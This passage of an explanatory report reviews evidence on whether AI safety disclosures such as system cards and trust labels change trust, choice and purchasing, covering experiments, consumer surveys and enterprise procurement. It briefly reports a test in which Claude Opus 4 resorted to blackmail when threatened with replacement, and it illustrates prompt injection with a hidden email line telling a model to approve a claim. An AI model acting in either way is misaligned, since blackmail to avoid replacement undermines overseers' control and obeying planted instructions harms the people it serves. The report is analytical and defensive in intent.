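The researchers then asked participants whether they thought they had been in the right, and whether they meant to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on either answer, so the flattery seems to have influenced even people who knew the chatbot might be flattering them.

The title's "but not its influence" is slightly too strong. Before the experiment, the team set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered. The best estimates were that the warnings reduced how much people felt in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but the 95% intervals extended to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a benefit as large as the drop in trust is possible. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer for the strongest warning, which could have increased people's intentions to do so by at most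 0.09.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed what people thought about the chatbot but not how it made them feel. Participants in every group felt about equally understood and cared for. They also note that warnings on false news stories have worked better. Those warnings address claims about the outside world, while a flattering chatbot affects how users see themselves.

People reported less trust in this chatbot while apparently relying on it almost as much as before, which is a problem for all the experiments that only collected ratings. A certification label could likewise add a point to someone's rating of MyJob without changing what they do with a real job application.

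The experiment also measured opinions of the chatbot, not of a company behind it. A developer's warning about its own product might make the developer look more honest even as it makes the product look worse, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When a certified system fails

Scharowski's interviewees said a label could encourage "blind trust", because the Swiss criteria don't cover how often the AI is right. To find out whether such trust lasts, researchers need to let people use a certified system and see it make mistakes.

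There is very little experimental evidence on trust labels for AI products. OwnYourAI, a company that markets AI to businesses, summarizes research in which certification reduced users' trust in unreliable systems, because users expected more from a certified system and were more disappointed when it performed poorly. Suppose people expect an ordinary system to be right 80% of the time and a certified one 95% of the time. If both are right 70% of the time, the ordinary system falls short of expectations by 10 percentage points and the certified one by 25.

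A vendor's summary is a weak source, and this one describes only an indirect effect, in which a label reduces trust through disappointed expectations. A label can also raise trust directly, which could offset some or all of that loss, so a certified system won't necessarily end up less trusted than an identical one without a label. If it does lose trust faster, the developer and the certifier would have reason to worry, but the loss isn't obviously bad, because people should trust an unreliable system less.

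### Who should issue a label

The Swiss survey asked who should be responsible for awarding a label. About 49% of answers named the government, 37% named a non-governmental organization, and only 5% named a company. The 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed separately also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify. Developers write system cards about their own models, so the cards fit neither preference.

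People who work with AI were less sure. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, mostly developers and engineers, and showed them prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels looked like the European Union's energy labels and graded models on things like accuracy, energy use and robustness. They weren't safety labels. The interviewees had volunteered in response to a public call, so they were probably more interested in labels than most of their colleagues. Five had worked with at least one of the researchers, which may also have biased them.

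Many interviewees liked the idea of a central, independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about subjectivity, including the risk that an authority could take bribes or that companies could game the grades, as one interviewee thought had happened with organic food. Others saw advantages in self-certification, as long as the method was open. One said that access to the certification framework "creates transparency and you can check" whether it works as expected. Another would rather test models himself than rely on a label.

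The difference between the two groups makes sense because a developer can download an image-recognition model, rerun the test and compare the grades. That makes self-certification fairly safe, since a company that cheats is likely to be caught. Someone applying for a loan can't rerun the test and has to rely on whoever did the checking.

High stakes may also change what people want from a certifier. In the research that OwnYourAI summarizes, participants wanted certification of high-risk systems to be mandatory, with real-world testing and frequent rechecks. Experts added that certifiers of medical AI should test how well the doctor and the system perform together, since a system that is accurate on its own may still mislead the person using it.

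### One glance or 200 pages

Most people will never read a system card, so a label could in principle give them its conclusion. Fischer's interviewees saw the appeal of a label. One said looking at it was like shopping for a washing machine, and others valued being able to compare models quickly. But several wanted the detail that a label leaves out, and saw labels as an addition to papers and model cards, not a replacement.

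Even a short label can confuse people. One of the practitioners took "robustness" to mean that a model rarely hallucinates, when it measured how well an image model copes with deliberately altered pictures. In Switzerland, only 2 of the 12 interviewees thought the criterion called "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the survey, 81% of people said they would prefer an AI system with the label, but only 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

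The detailed label in de Almeida's second experiment raised cognitive trust by about half a point more than the simple one, even though it only listed the names of seven principles and gave no test results for MyJob. A 200-page system card might raise trust in a similar way, whether or not people read it, but none of these experiments tested that.

A single verdict on a frontier model would also require deciding how to combine its risks, which is hard when a model like GPT-6 Astra improves in one respect and gets worse in another. Pfeuffer deliberately left the thresholds for the three colours undefined because objective criteria don't yet exist. Whoever designs a safety label will also partly decide which risks people think about. Fischer's interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label.

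A label can also remain valid after the product it describes has been replaced. The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits during that time, while a frontier developer may replace a model after a few months. An assessment of the company's procedures could stay valid for longer, but it would provide little evidence about whether a particular model helps people build weapons.

A narrower label would avoid some of these problems. For instance, it could state that a named outside body tested the model's refusals before release, and link to the results. A customer could understand that claim at a glance, and a more careful reader could check it against the system card.

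## A simulated market with good and bad AI systems

Most of the label experiments only asked people to rate AI products, so they couldn't show what people do with a disclosure when a mistake costs them money. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, paid 330 people for correct decisions, which they could make alone or hand to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were very bad, and the researchers varied how much participants could find out about them. The disclosures gave at most two facts per system, far less than a 200-page system card.

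### The lemons problem

In American slang, a lemon is a car that turns out to be defective after someone has bought it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Owners know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. That is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners leave the market.

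The three products worth $90, $60 and $30 also show this. Suppose no seller can prove quality, and each would rather keep a product than sell it for less than 80% of its value. Buyers offer the average value, $60. The owner of the $90 product wants at least $72 and leaves. Buyers then offer $45, the average of the remaining two, but the owner of the $60 product wants at least $48 and also leaves. Only the $30 product is sold.

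Lecture notes from MIT describe this principle and unraveling as "roughly inverses". If sellers can prove their quality, the best one discloses first and the others follow, but if they can't, the best one leaves the market first and the others follow. So if AI markets resemble Akerlof's, credible disclosure could help buyers and also help keep careful developers in business.

The experiment tests only the buyers' side of this. The AI systems were simulated, and their "sellers" couldn't change prices or leave the market.

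### Ten systems and thirty decisions

Participants did three tasks, with ten rounds of each. They judged whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, whether it came from the participant or an AI system. A wrong answer earned nothing. Including a fixed payment of £2.50, people made about £4.40 for 25 minutes. After every round, they learned whether the answer was right and the pool of ten systems was reshuffled, so they couldn't find a good one and stick with it.

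Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, which is far worse than guessing. The pool always contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group, but nobody told participants how many.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on a test, which could mislead them. All the good systems scored about 90%. So did a third of the lemons, which did well on the test but badly in use because of poor training data. The other lemons scored about 65%. A low score therefore always meant a lemon, but a high score could mean either kind of system. Participants knew how often lemons got high scores.

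A final group saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified every lemon. The researchers ran this version only with nine lemons, and the group had 30 people, while the other six had 50 each.

### The value of delegating

In the market with six lemons, a typical person deciding alone would earn 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 coins on average, because Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that such a person would be right 55% of the time. Using a good system would earn 0.90 × 30 = 27 coins on average, and using a lemon would earn 0.15 × 30 = 4.5.

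Someone who sees only names has to pick at random, with a 40% chance of a good system:

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins

That is 3 coins worse than deciding alone, so this person shouldn't delegate.

Someone who sees accuracy can rule out the four lemons with low scores. Of the six systems left, four are good and two are lemons:

4/6 × 27 + 2/6 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins

That is 3 coins better than deciding alone, so this person should delegate every time. The same calculation for the other markets gives these average gains or losses from delegating one decision:

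| Lemons in the pool | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +3.8 | +7.7 | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | −3.0 | +3.0 | not tested |
| 9 of 10 | −9.8 | −6.4 | +10.5 |

Erlei and colleagues report slightly different figures for three and nine lemons, but the signs are the same. A typical person should always delegate when there are three lemons, and should never delegate when there are nine unless they can see data quality. Accuracy scores reverse the best choice only in the middle market.

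### What participants did

People delegated less when there were more lemons, but the adjustment was much too small. Excluding the group that saw data quality, people delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They also learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. Their guesses of how many lemons were in the pool were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and the guesses didn't improve much.

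Showing accuracy had no detectable effect on how often people delegated in any of the three markets, but it did change which systems they picked. The odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon fell by about 91% with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Avoiding every low score would cut the odds by two thirds in each market, and participants came fairly close to this in the markets with six and nine lemons. The 91% is more than the scores alone should make possible, so it probably isn't very precise.

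Choosing better systems earned people more money, at least when lemons weren't too common. Ten decisions could earn at most 300 coins. In the market with three lemons, people who saw accuracy earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names. The gain was 24 coins with six lemons and 8 with nine, and the last was not statistically significant. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the scores took more effort to use when more of them were ambiguous. But the scores were also less useful in the market with nine lemons, because someone who avoided every low score still had to choose among one good system and three lemons.

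They also say that accuracy scores offset a doubling of the number of lemons, which is a bit generous. People who saw only names earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions with six lemons than with three. People who saw accuracy scores with six lemons still earned 14 fewer than those who saw only names with three, so the scores made up nearly two thirds of the loss.

Among participants facing nine lemons, those who saw both accuracy and data quality did much better than the rest, earning 91 coins more per ten decisions than those who saw only names. But they delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Always delegating to such a system would have earned them 810 coins on average over the 30 rounds. They earned 147 coins less than that, a shortfall of about 18%.

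It isn't clear why. Participants seem to have understood the information, because they nearly always picked the good system when they did delegate. Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion, but this is a poor explanation. Both options pay 30 coins or nothing, so a 90% chance is better than a 55% chance however much someone dislikes risk, and people's stated willingness to take risks didn't predict delegation. The researchers also suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. These are all plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

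### Better choices and more use

Accuracy scores improved people's choices without making them use AI more. A study that measures trust by counting users could miss this effect. If the researchers had recorded only how often people delegated, they would have concluded that the scores did nothing. Hugging Face download counts have a similar limitation, since they measure use rather than the quality of people's choices.

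Using AI more isn't always better. When people faced nine bad AI systems ("lemons") and saw only the systems' names, they still delegated about a third of their decisions and typically lost money by doing so. They would have earned more if a disclosure had put them off AI altogether. When they could see both accuracy and data quality, delegating became the right choice and they did it more, though still too little. This is roughly calibrated trust, with a strong bias towards deciding alone.

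Accuracy scores steered participants away from bad systems, so the maker of a good system would have gained customers even though total use stayed flat. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that disclosure benefits developers who deserve trust, but much less to the idea that it makes people more willing to use AI in general.

### Paying for a verified label

Alexander Erlei, an economist at the University of Göttingen, also led an experiment on whether people would pay for disclosure. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people shopped on an invented website using coins worth two cents each. They could take a standard basket worth 20 coins or share personal data with an AI system and get a personalized one worth 35. The data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more for their next purchase.

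Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced a random surcharge of the same size and likelihood instead of a leak. When people knew the exact chance, about half used the AI, whether they faced a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only the range, 56% of those facing a surcharge used it, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might be leaked and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might be leaked. A vague warning about data may therefore deter more people than a precise one, even if the risk is about the same.

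Participants could then bid up to 30 coins for a privacy label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price. Under this method, people do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them.

The label should never be worth more than 15 coins, because it guarantees a gain of 35 and anyone can get 20 without it by taking the standard basket. People who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.7 on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had expected the reverse, since people who had already accepted the risk should have had less to gain from removing it. The researchers take the high bids as a sign of strong demand for transparency.

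That reading may be too optimistic. The midpoint of the bidding scale was 15, so people who guessed near the middle would appear to have worked out the right answer. Bids were also about the same in the comparison group, where people bid to avoid an ordinary surcharge instead of a leak, so people may have been paying for certainty, with privacy adding little. However, people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who learned that they owed the surcharge barely changed theirs.

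In the second round, 80% of people with the label used the AI, compared with 43% of people without it. Some of this gap probably comes from who got the label rather than from disclosure itself, because high bidders were more likely to win the label and people who already used the AI tended to bid more.

### Advisers with visible objectives

Buyers sometimes most want to know whose interests an AI system serves. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in a market for expert services, a bit like car repair. Consumers had a problem but didn't know whether it was big or small. An expert could tell which it was, and chose between a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems and an expensive one that fixed both. The expert could also give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Consumers got 10 points for a solved problem, before paying the expert,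 and 1.6 points if they stayed out of the market.

Experts could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In some markets, the model was always instructed to maximize the expert's earnings. In others, the experts chose its objective, and many told it to maximize the combined earnings of expert and consumer. There were again 610 consumers. All saw the prices and whether each expert used the model, but only some saw the model's objective.

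| Model's objective | Consumers who went to an expert, objective hidden | Same, objective visible | Consumers' average earnings, hidden | Same, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's earnings | 70% | 56% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | 66% | 80% | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Showing the objective made people use experts less in one case and more in the other, and consumers' average earnings were higher in both. When experts chose the objective, 53% of consumers went to an expert with a self-interested model if the objective was hidden, compared with 11% if it was shown. The share going to experts whose model maximized combined earnings rose from 20% to 58% when the objective was shown.

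The experts had less reason to like disclosure. They earned the most, 1.9 points each, when the model was always self-interested and consumers couldn't see that. Their earnings fell to 1.1 points when consumers could. The experts didn't know that consumers might see the objectives they picked, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure would have led them to pick better ones.

Disclosure mattered less when other protections were strong. Under a rule that forced experts to solve the problem, disclosing the objectives did not significantly change the total earnings of consumers and experts.

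### What the designs assume

The disclosures in all three experiments were much easier to use than a system card. What participants read was true, and they had no reason to doubt it. Even the misleading accuracy scores were genuine test results, and participants knew how often a system with a high score was a lemon. Buyers of real AI systems don't know how often a good benchmark score fails to carry over to their own work, and they may doubt the score itself.

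The information in the lemons experiment was also much easier to compare than developers' safety reports are. People could hover over each of ten systems and see the same one or two facts about it just before choosing. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that safety, fairness and robustness are harder to quantify than accuracy, and that people might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure.

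Participants also suffered the consequences of their own bad choices, usually within seconds, but many of the risks described in a frontier system card would fall on other people. Someone choosing a model to write emails loses nothing directly if the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, so even a clear figure for that risk might not change their choice.

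## How people choose among AI assistants

Participants in the lemons experiment could check each system's test results when they chose, but people choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini don't get a list of results like that. Several researchers have surveyed or interviewed people who use real assistants, but they asked mostly about trust, privacy and price, so their findings are only indirectly relevant to system cards.

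### The most trusted assistant isn't the most used

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Jennifer Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users.

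ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. The choice depended a lot on the task. For coding, Claude's share was 33% and ChatGPT's was 39%. Habit mattered too. People who mainly used Claude rated it 3.3 out of 5 as a reason for their choice, and users of the other assistants rated it higher.

Only 35–37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general, so Zou also asked people to rank the platforms by trust. Among people who ranked both assistants in each comparison, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. Yet Claude has 7% of the market, far less than we would expect if trust decided which assistant people used. But only 592 people ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, and they probably knew more about AI products than most people do.

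For individuals, trust and use do go together. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and about 78%. Zou thinks people come to trust Claude by using it, but she accepts that the people who start using an assistant may be those who already trust it. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 American users in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* and also found that frequent users trusted chatbots more and saw less risk in them, but they couldn't tell whether trust or use came first either. If Zou is right, a safety report would build trust mainly by persuading people to try the product.

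Zou's sample also seems to contain too many Claude users. About 34% had used Claude in the past month, whereas a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026) found that 6% of US adults had used it. If about half of adults use chatbots, that is about 12% of chatbot users. Claude use probably didn't grow enough between the two surveys to explain the gap. Weighting by age and education can't fix this if people on Prolific are keener on AI than others of the same age and education.

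### What people would pay to avoid

Zou also ran a discrete-choice experiment, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between products with different combinations of features. Each person made six choices between two invented AI plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained its model on conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

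Zou's model gives each plan a score, which economists call its utility:

U = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Training + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price + ε

"Review", "Training" and "Ads" are each 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. "Price" is in dollars per month, and ε covers everything else that might sway someone. Each β, estimated from people's choices, is the amount a feature changes the score, and it is negative when people dislike the feature. The bigger the gap between two plans' scores, the more often people choose the one with the higher score.

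The scores have no natural unit, but the price coefficient can convert them into dollars. Human review changes a plan's score by β₁, and each dollar on the price changes it by β₄. So β₁ ÷ β₄ is the discount that would exactly make up for human review. Zou doesn't publish the coefficients, but suppose they are −0.448 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar:

−0.448 ÷ −0.04 = 11.2

A plan with human review would have to cost $11.20 a month less than one without it to be equally attractive. If both cost the same, about 61% of people would choose the one without human review.

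| | Value of avoiding it, per month | Increase in chance of choosing the plan | Main reason for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | 11.6 points | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | n/a | about −1 point per extra $1 | 38% |

People valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

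The ranking of the three privacy features is easier to believe than the dollar values, which are probably too high. Nobody was spending real money, and listing three privacy features draws attention to privacy. Zou also excluded the choices in which people rejected both plans, which may have removed some of those least willing to pay. In the same survey, only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

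None of the plans mentioned safety testing, so the experiment can't show what a safety report is worth to customers. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a similar experiment with about 5,000 Americans. The features they plan to vary include the type of provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fees, but they don't list safety testing, and they haven't posted any results. Safety testing would be easy to add by having some plans state that an independent lab had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The same division would then give the amount customers would pay for that testing. The amount might well be low, since much of the benefit goes to people other than the customer.

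### Who reads the documents

No published figure seems to exist for how many customers open a system card, or would recognise one. The best evidence on what people read comes from Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 21 American users between August and October 2025 for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. They advertised the study without mentioning security or privacy, so that participants would be less likely to give answers meant to sound good or please the researchers.

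Fourteen of the 21 said popularity had influenced their choice of assistant, 12 mentioned how well it suited their needs, and seven mentioned price. Seven also brought up security or privacy without prompting, but about half of the 21 said they couldn't find usable information on it when they were choosing. By contrast, MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* describes a survey in which about 1,000 British and American consumers called trust one of the most important factors in their loyalty to a chatbot brand, though they could say so without having to act on it.

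Fifteen of Cao's interviewees had consulted official documents about security and privacy. Thirteen skimmed them, and two had an AI tool summarize them. They described terms and conditions and privacy policies, not system cards, which Cao and colleagues class as documents for experts. One person said a privacy policy had made her feel "a little bit better", although she didn't understand all of it and soon got bored. So a document can reassure someone who has barely read it, but this isn't calibrated trust, because a bad policy of the same length might have reassured her as much.

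Eight interviewees doubted what the companies told them. One had cut back on ChatGPT after learning that users' chats had appeared in Google searches, and now wondered whether other companies' privacy policies were true. Four wanted independent evaluations, and one of them imagined a website with audits of all the companies, so that consumers could compare them.

In *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data*, a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, a higher share of respondents (48%) said they read privacy policies and reports, up from 43% in 2025. That is probably an upper limit for privacy policies, because people tend to exaggerate how much they read, and "read" may include skimming. The share who read system cards must be much smaller, because customers usually have to accept a privacy policy when they sign up but may never come across a system card. When Anthropic published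 its 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison had to link directly to the PDF because he couldn't find a web page for it. Only 51% of American adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had even heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT.

### Trust in named companies

Polls about individual AI companies mostly show that people don't have an opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) includes ratings that the polling company Morning Consult collected from American adults in March and April 2026. The last column below leaves out people with no opinion.

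| Brand | Trust a lot or some | No opinion | Little or no trust | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 47% | 15% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 47% | 16% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 73% | 9% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 44% | 23% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 32% | 30% | 56% |

Anthropic doesn't come first here, although Claude did in Zou's rankings. Zou surveyed only people who use AI and asked about the product rather than the company, which can make a big difference. In Morning Consult's American data, ChatGPT had a net trust score (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) of 18, while OpenAI's was about 9. Some people may trust the chatbot without trusting the company. OpenAI's score may also be lower because fewer people have heard of it.

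Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. All three developers publish model or system cards, so publishing them can't fully explain these differences. Politics seems to matter more for OpenAI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, although supporters of both parties could read the same documents. Anthropic's gap in the same poll was only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026).

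Surveys about the industry as a whole go back further. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of people had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Developers published thousands of pages about safety between those dates. The pages may have had no effect on confidence, or they may have offset some of the bad news about AI. Other polling found that attitudes worsened more recently, with the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rising from 31% to 39% in a year (Gallup, 2026).

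Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. The exact percentages depend heavily on the question, and Roser noted that many people choose a neutral answer when one is offered.

One of Laughlin's questions comes close to measuring whether disclosure has worked. Only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. No positive statement got more than 31% agreement, but 13% is still a poor result for an industry whose largest companies publish hundreds of pages on this subject. Most people either don't know about the documents or aren't impressed by them.

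People might believe safety information more readily if it came from someone other than the developer. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) commissioned, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. AI companies had the lowest figure of any institution on the list.

### Worried people who keep using AI

Low trust hasn't stopped people from using AI. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust in the industry began to fall in late 2025. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also describes dislike for AI companies alongside regular use of AI, including for health questions.

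F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026). It found that 83.9% of active users were concerned about at least two issues with chatbots and still used them at least weekly. Concern may nevertheless affect behaviour, because this figure leaves out anyone whose concerns made them stop. Distrust does keep some people away, since 42.9% of the survey's 280 non-users said they didn't trust chatbots. That is about 120 people, or 8% of the whole sample.

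Non-users are hard to win over. In an F-Secure survey, 51.4% of them said they wouldn't use a chatbot even with a strong security guarantee. Among the 73 who gave distrust but not lack of need as a reason for staying away, 70% said the same. These results are more credible because F-Secure presumably hoped for the opposite answer. Non-users also wanted protection much more than information, which is mostly what a system card provides. About 46% wanted a feature that detects scams and manipulation, while only 11% wanted a reliability score for answers.

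People who worry about their privacy may also not know how to protect it. More than 80% of Zou's respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Zou counted how many of five privacy tools, such as temporary chats, each person had used. After she adjusted for other differences between respondents, those who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more tools than those who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more tools.

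Zou goes too far in concluding that knowledge, not concern, determines whether people act. Moving from the bottom of the concern scale to the top would add about 0.67 tools, twice as much as knowing the policy, and some people probably know the policy because they were worried enough to look it up. But if most users don't know whether a company trains on their conversations, few are likely to know how its model scored on a biology test.

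People seem to like the idea of more safety testing. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. Among those who use AI every day, 78% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. In the same group, 72% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, though they were already using AI every day without one. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to linking safety evaluations with trust. But the question combined evaluation with a slowdown, and it came from an organization that sells companies data on how their disclosures compare.

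### If customers never see the cards

If most customers never see a system card, those customers can't drive unraveling. Someone who doesn't know that system cards exist won't notice when one is missing, so a developer doesn't lose these customers by publishing nothing.

Customers could still benefit from other people reading safety evaluations. Ten of the 14 interviewees who mentioned popularity to Cao and colleagues treated it as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that if he had a problem with ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". This would be sensible if enough users chose on the basis of safety, because the popular products would then tend to be the safe ones. But people mostly choose on popularity, usefulness and price, so a product's popularity is weak evidence of its safety.

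People who don't read system cards can still learn about them from journalists and reviewers who do. Six of Cao's interviewees looked at articles or online forums for information on security and privacy, and one avoided Grok, xAI's chatbot, because of articles about how it used people's data. His decision wasn't based on a safety test, but news about one could affect people's choices in the same way.

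The main difficulty is that AI news reaches fewer people than one might expect. In February 2026, the US military publicly threatened Anthropic over the limits it placed on military use of its models, a dispute that got far more coverage than a routine system card does. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked 1,976 American adults about the dispute at the time. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about it, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all".

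Coverage of the dispute could still matter to a company of Anthropic's size, even if most people missed it. In surveys in March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the share of American adults who used Claude each week went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3%. About three times as many adults, 12%, had heard a lot about the dispute. If one in ten of them had started using Claude, that would account for nearly all of the increase. There is no evidence that they did, and the upward trend was only just statistically significant, so the example shows only that such an effect is possible. The same number of new users would be a much smaller proportional increase for ChatGPT, which has far more users.

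Journalists also don't report a representative sample of what a card contains. Willison recommended the Claude 4 card partly for its "particularly spicy notes", and the part that reached the general public was a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Fortune (2025) described the test as a "highly engineered experiment". Passed tests aren't news, so someone who follows AI only through headlines will mostly hear about failures, and mostly about those at companies that looked for and published them.

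## What business and government buyers ask for

Organizations are more likely than individuals to read a supplier's documents before choosing an AI model. Many employ people to do this, so safety reports should be most likely to influence purchases here. But much of what these buyers check is data security, meaning whether the supplier will protect their information from leaks and from uses they haven't agreed to. This is separate from the safety of the model, since a supplier could protect its customers' files perfectly and still sell a model that helps people build weapons.

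### From the questionnaire to the contract

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read customers' emails and draft replies. Its security team will probably start by sending the supplier a questionnaire about encryption, where data is stored, which employees can see it, and how quickly the supplier would report a breach. Most of the questions would be the same if the insurer were buying payroll software.

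Suppliers can answer many of these questions with an audit report. A common kind is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls and sometimes on related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Suppliers usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public rarely sees them.

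ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 that is specific to AI. To earn a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has a system for managing AI, with people responsible for it, regular risk assessments and a way of fixing problems. The standard sets no pass mark for models, so a company could follow its procedures, keep its certificate and still release a model that does badly on a safety test.

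The contract then sets out what the supplier may do with the insurer's data, such as whether it can train on the emails and how long it can keep them. Most chatbot users in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. A company can get the answer in writing and sue if it's false.

Contracts can also cover changes to the model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the structure of a US government clause that combines notice of changes with access to the new model and the right to test it. With notice alone, a buyer would know when its current model will disappear, but not whether the replacement can do the job. Zava is one practitioner, and warns that private companies may lack the government's bargaining power.

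By the end of this process, the insurer's questions and the places to look for answers might be as follows:

| Question | Main source of an answer |
|---|---|
| Can the supplier train on our data? | Contract |
| Do its security controls work? | SOC 2 report |
| Does it have a process for managing AI risks? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| How did the model behave in the developer's tests? | System card |
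| How will it behave with our data and tools? | The buyer's own tests |

### What a system card can't answer

The most useful parts of a system card for the insurer would be those on how often the model makes things up and how well it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. For example, an email might contain a line in white type telling the model to approve the sender's claim. The pages on biological weapons matter less to this decision.

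Even the relevant numbers can't tell the insurer whether its own system will be safe. Suppose the card reports that hidden instructions work once in 200 attempts, and the insurer receives 100 such emails a month:

100 × 1/200 = 0.5 successful attacks a month, or 6 a year

That means six odd drafts if staff check every draft, but it could mean six fraudulent payments if the model can pay claims by itself. The developer doesn't know how many attacks the insurer will face or what the insurer will let the model do.

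The success rate may not carry over either, because the developer tested the model with its own instructions, tools and filters. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, refusal rates differed sharply between versions with and without the outer filters.

System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a company that takes three months to approve a supplier could finish its review with a card for the previous model. The insurer would do better to build a test from its own old emails, with hidden instructions planted in some of them, and rerun the test whenever the model changes.

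### Surveys of business buyers

Surveys could show how much weight companies give to each of these documents, but the organizations that run them often have a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, for instance, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and ranked Anthropic as the largest supplier of language models to businesses, with 32% of the market compared with OpenAI's 25%. Menlo also reported that companies switched models more for better performance than for lower prices, and that only 11% had changed supplier in the past year. Because Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and the sample was small, the survey is weak evidence about market share. It is slightly better evidence that performance matters, since buyers had no obvious reason to hide a concern for safety.

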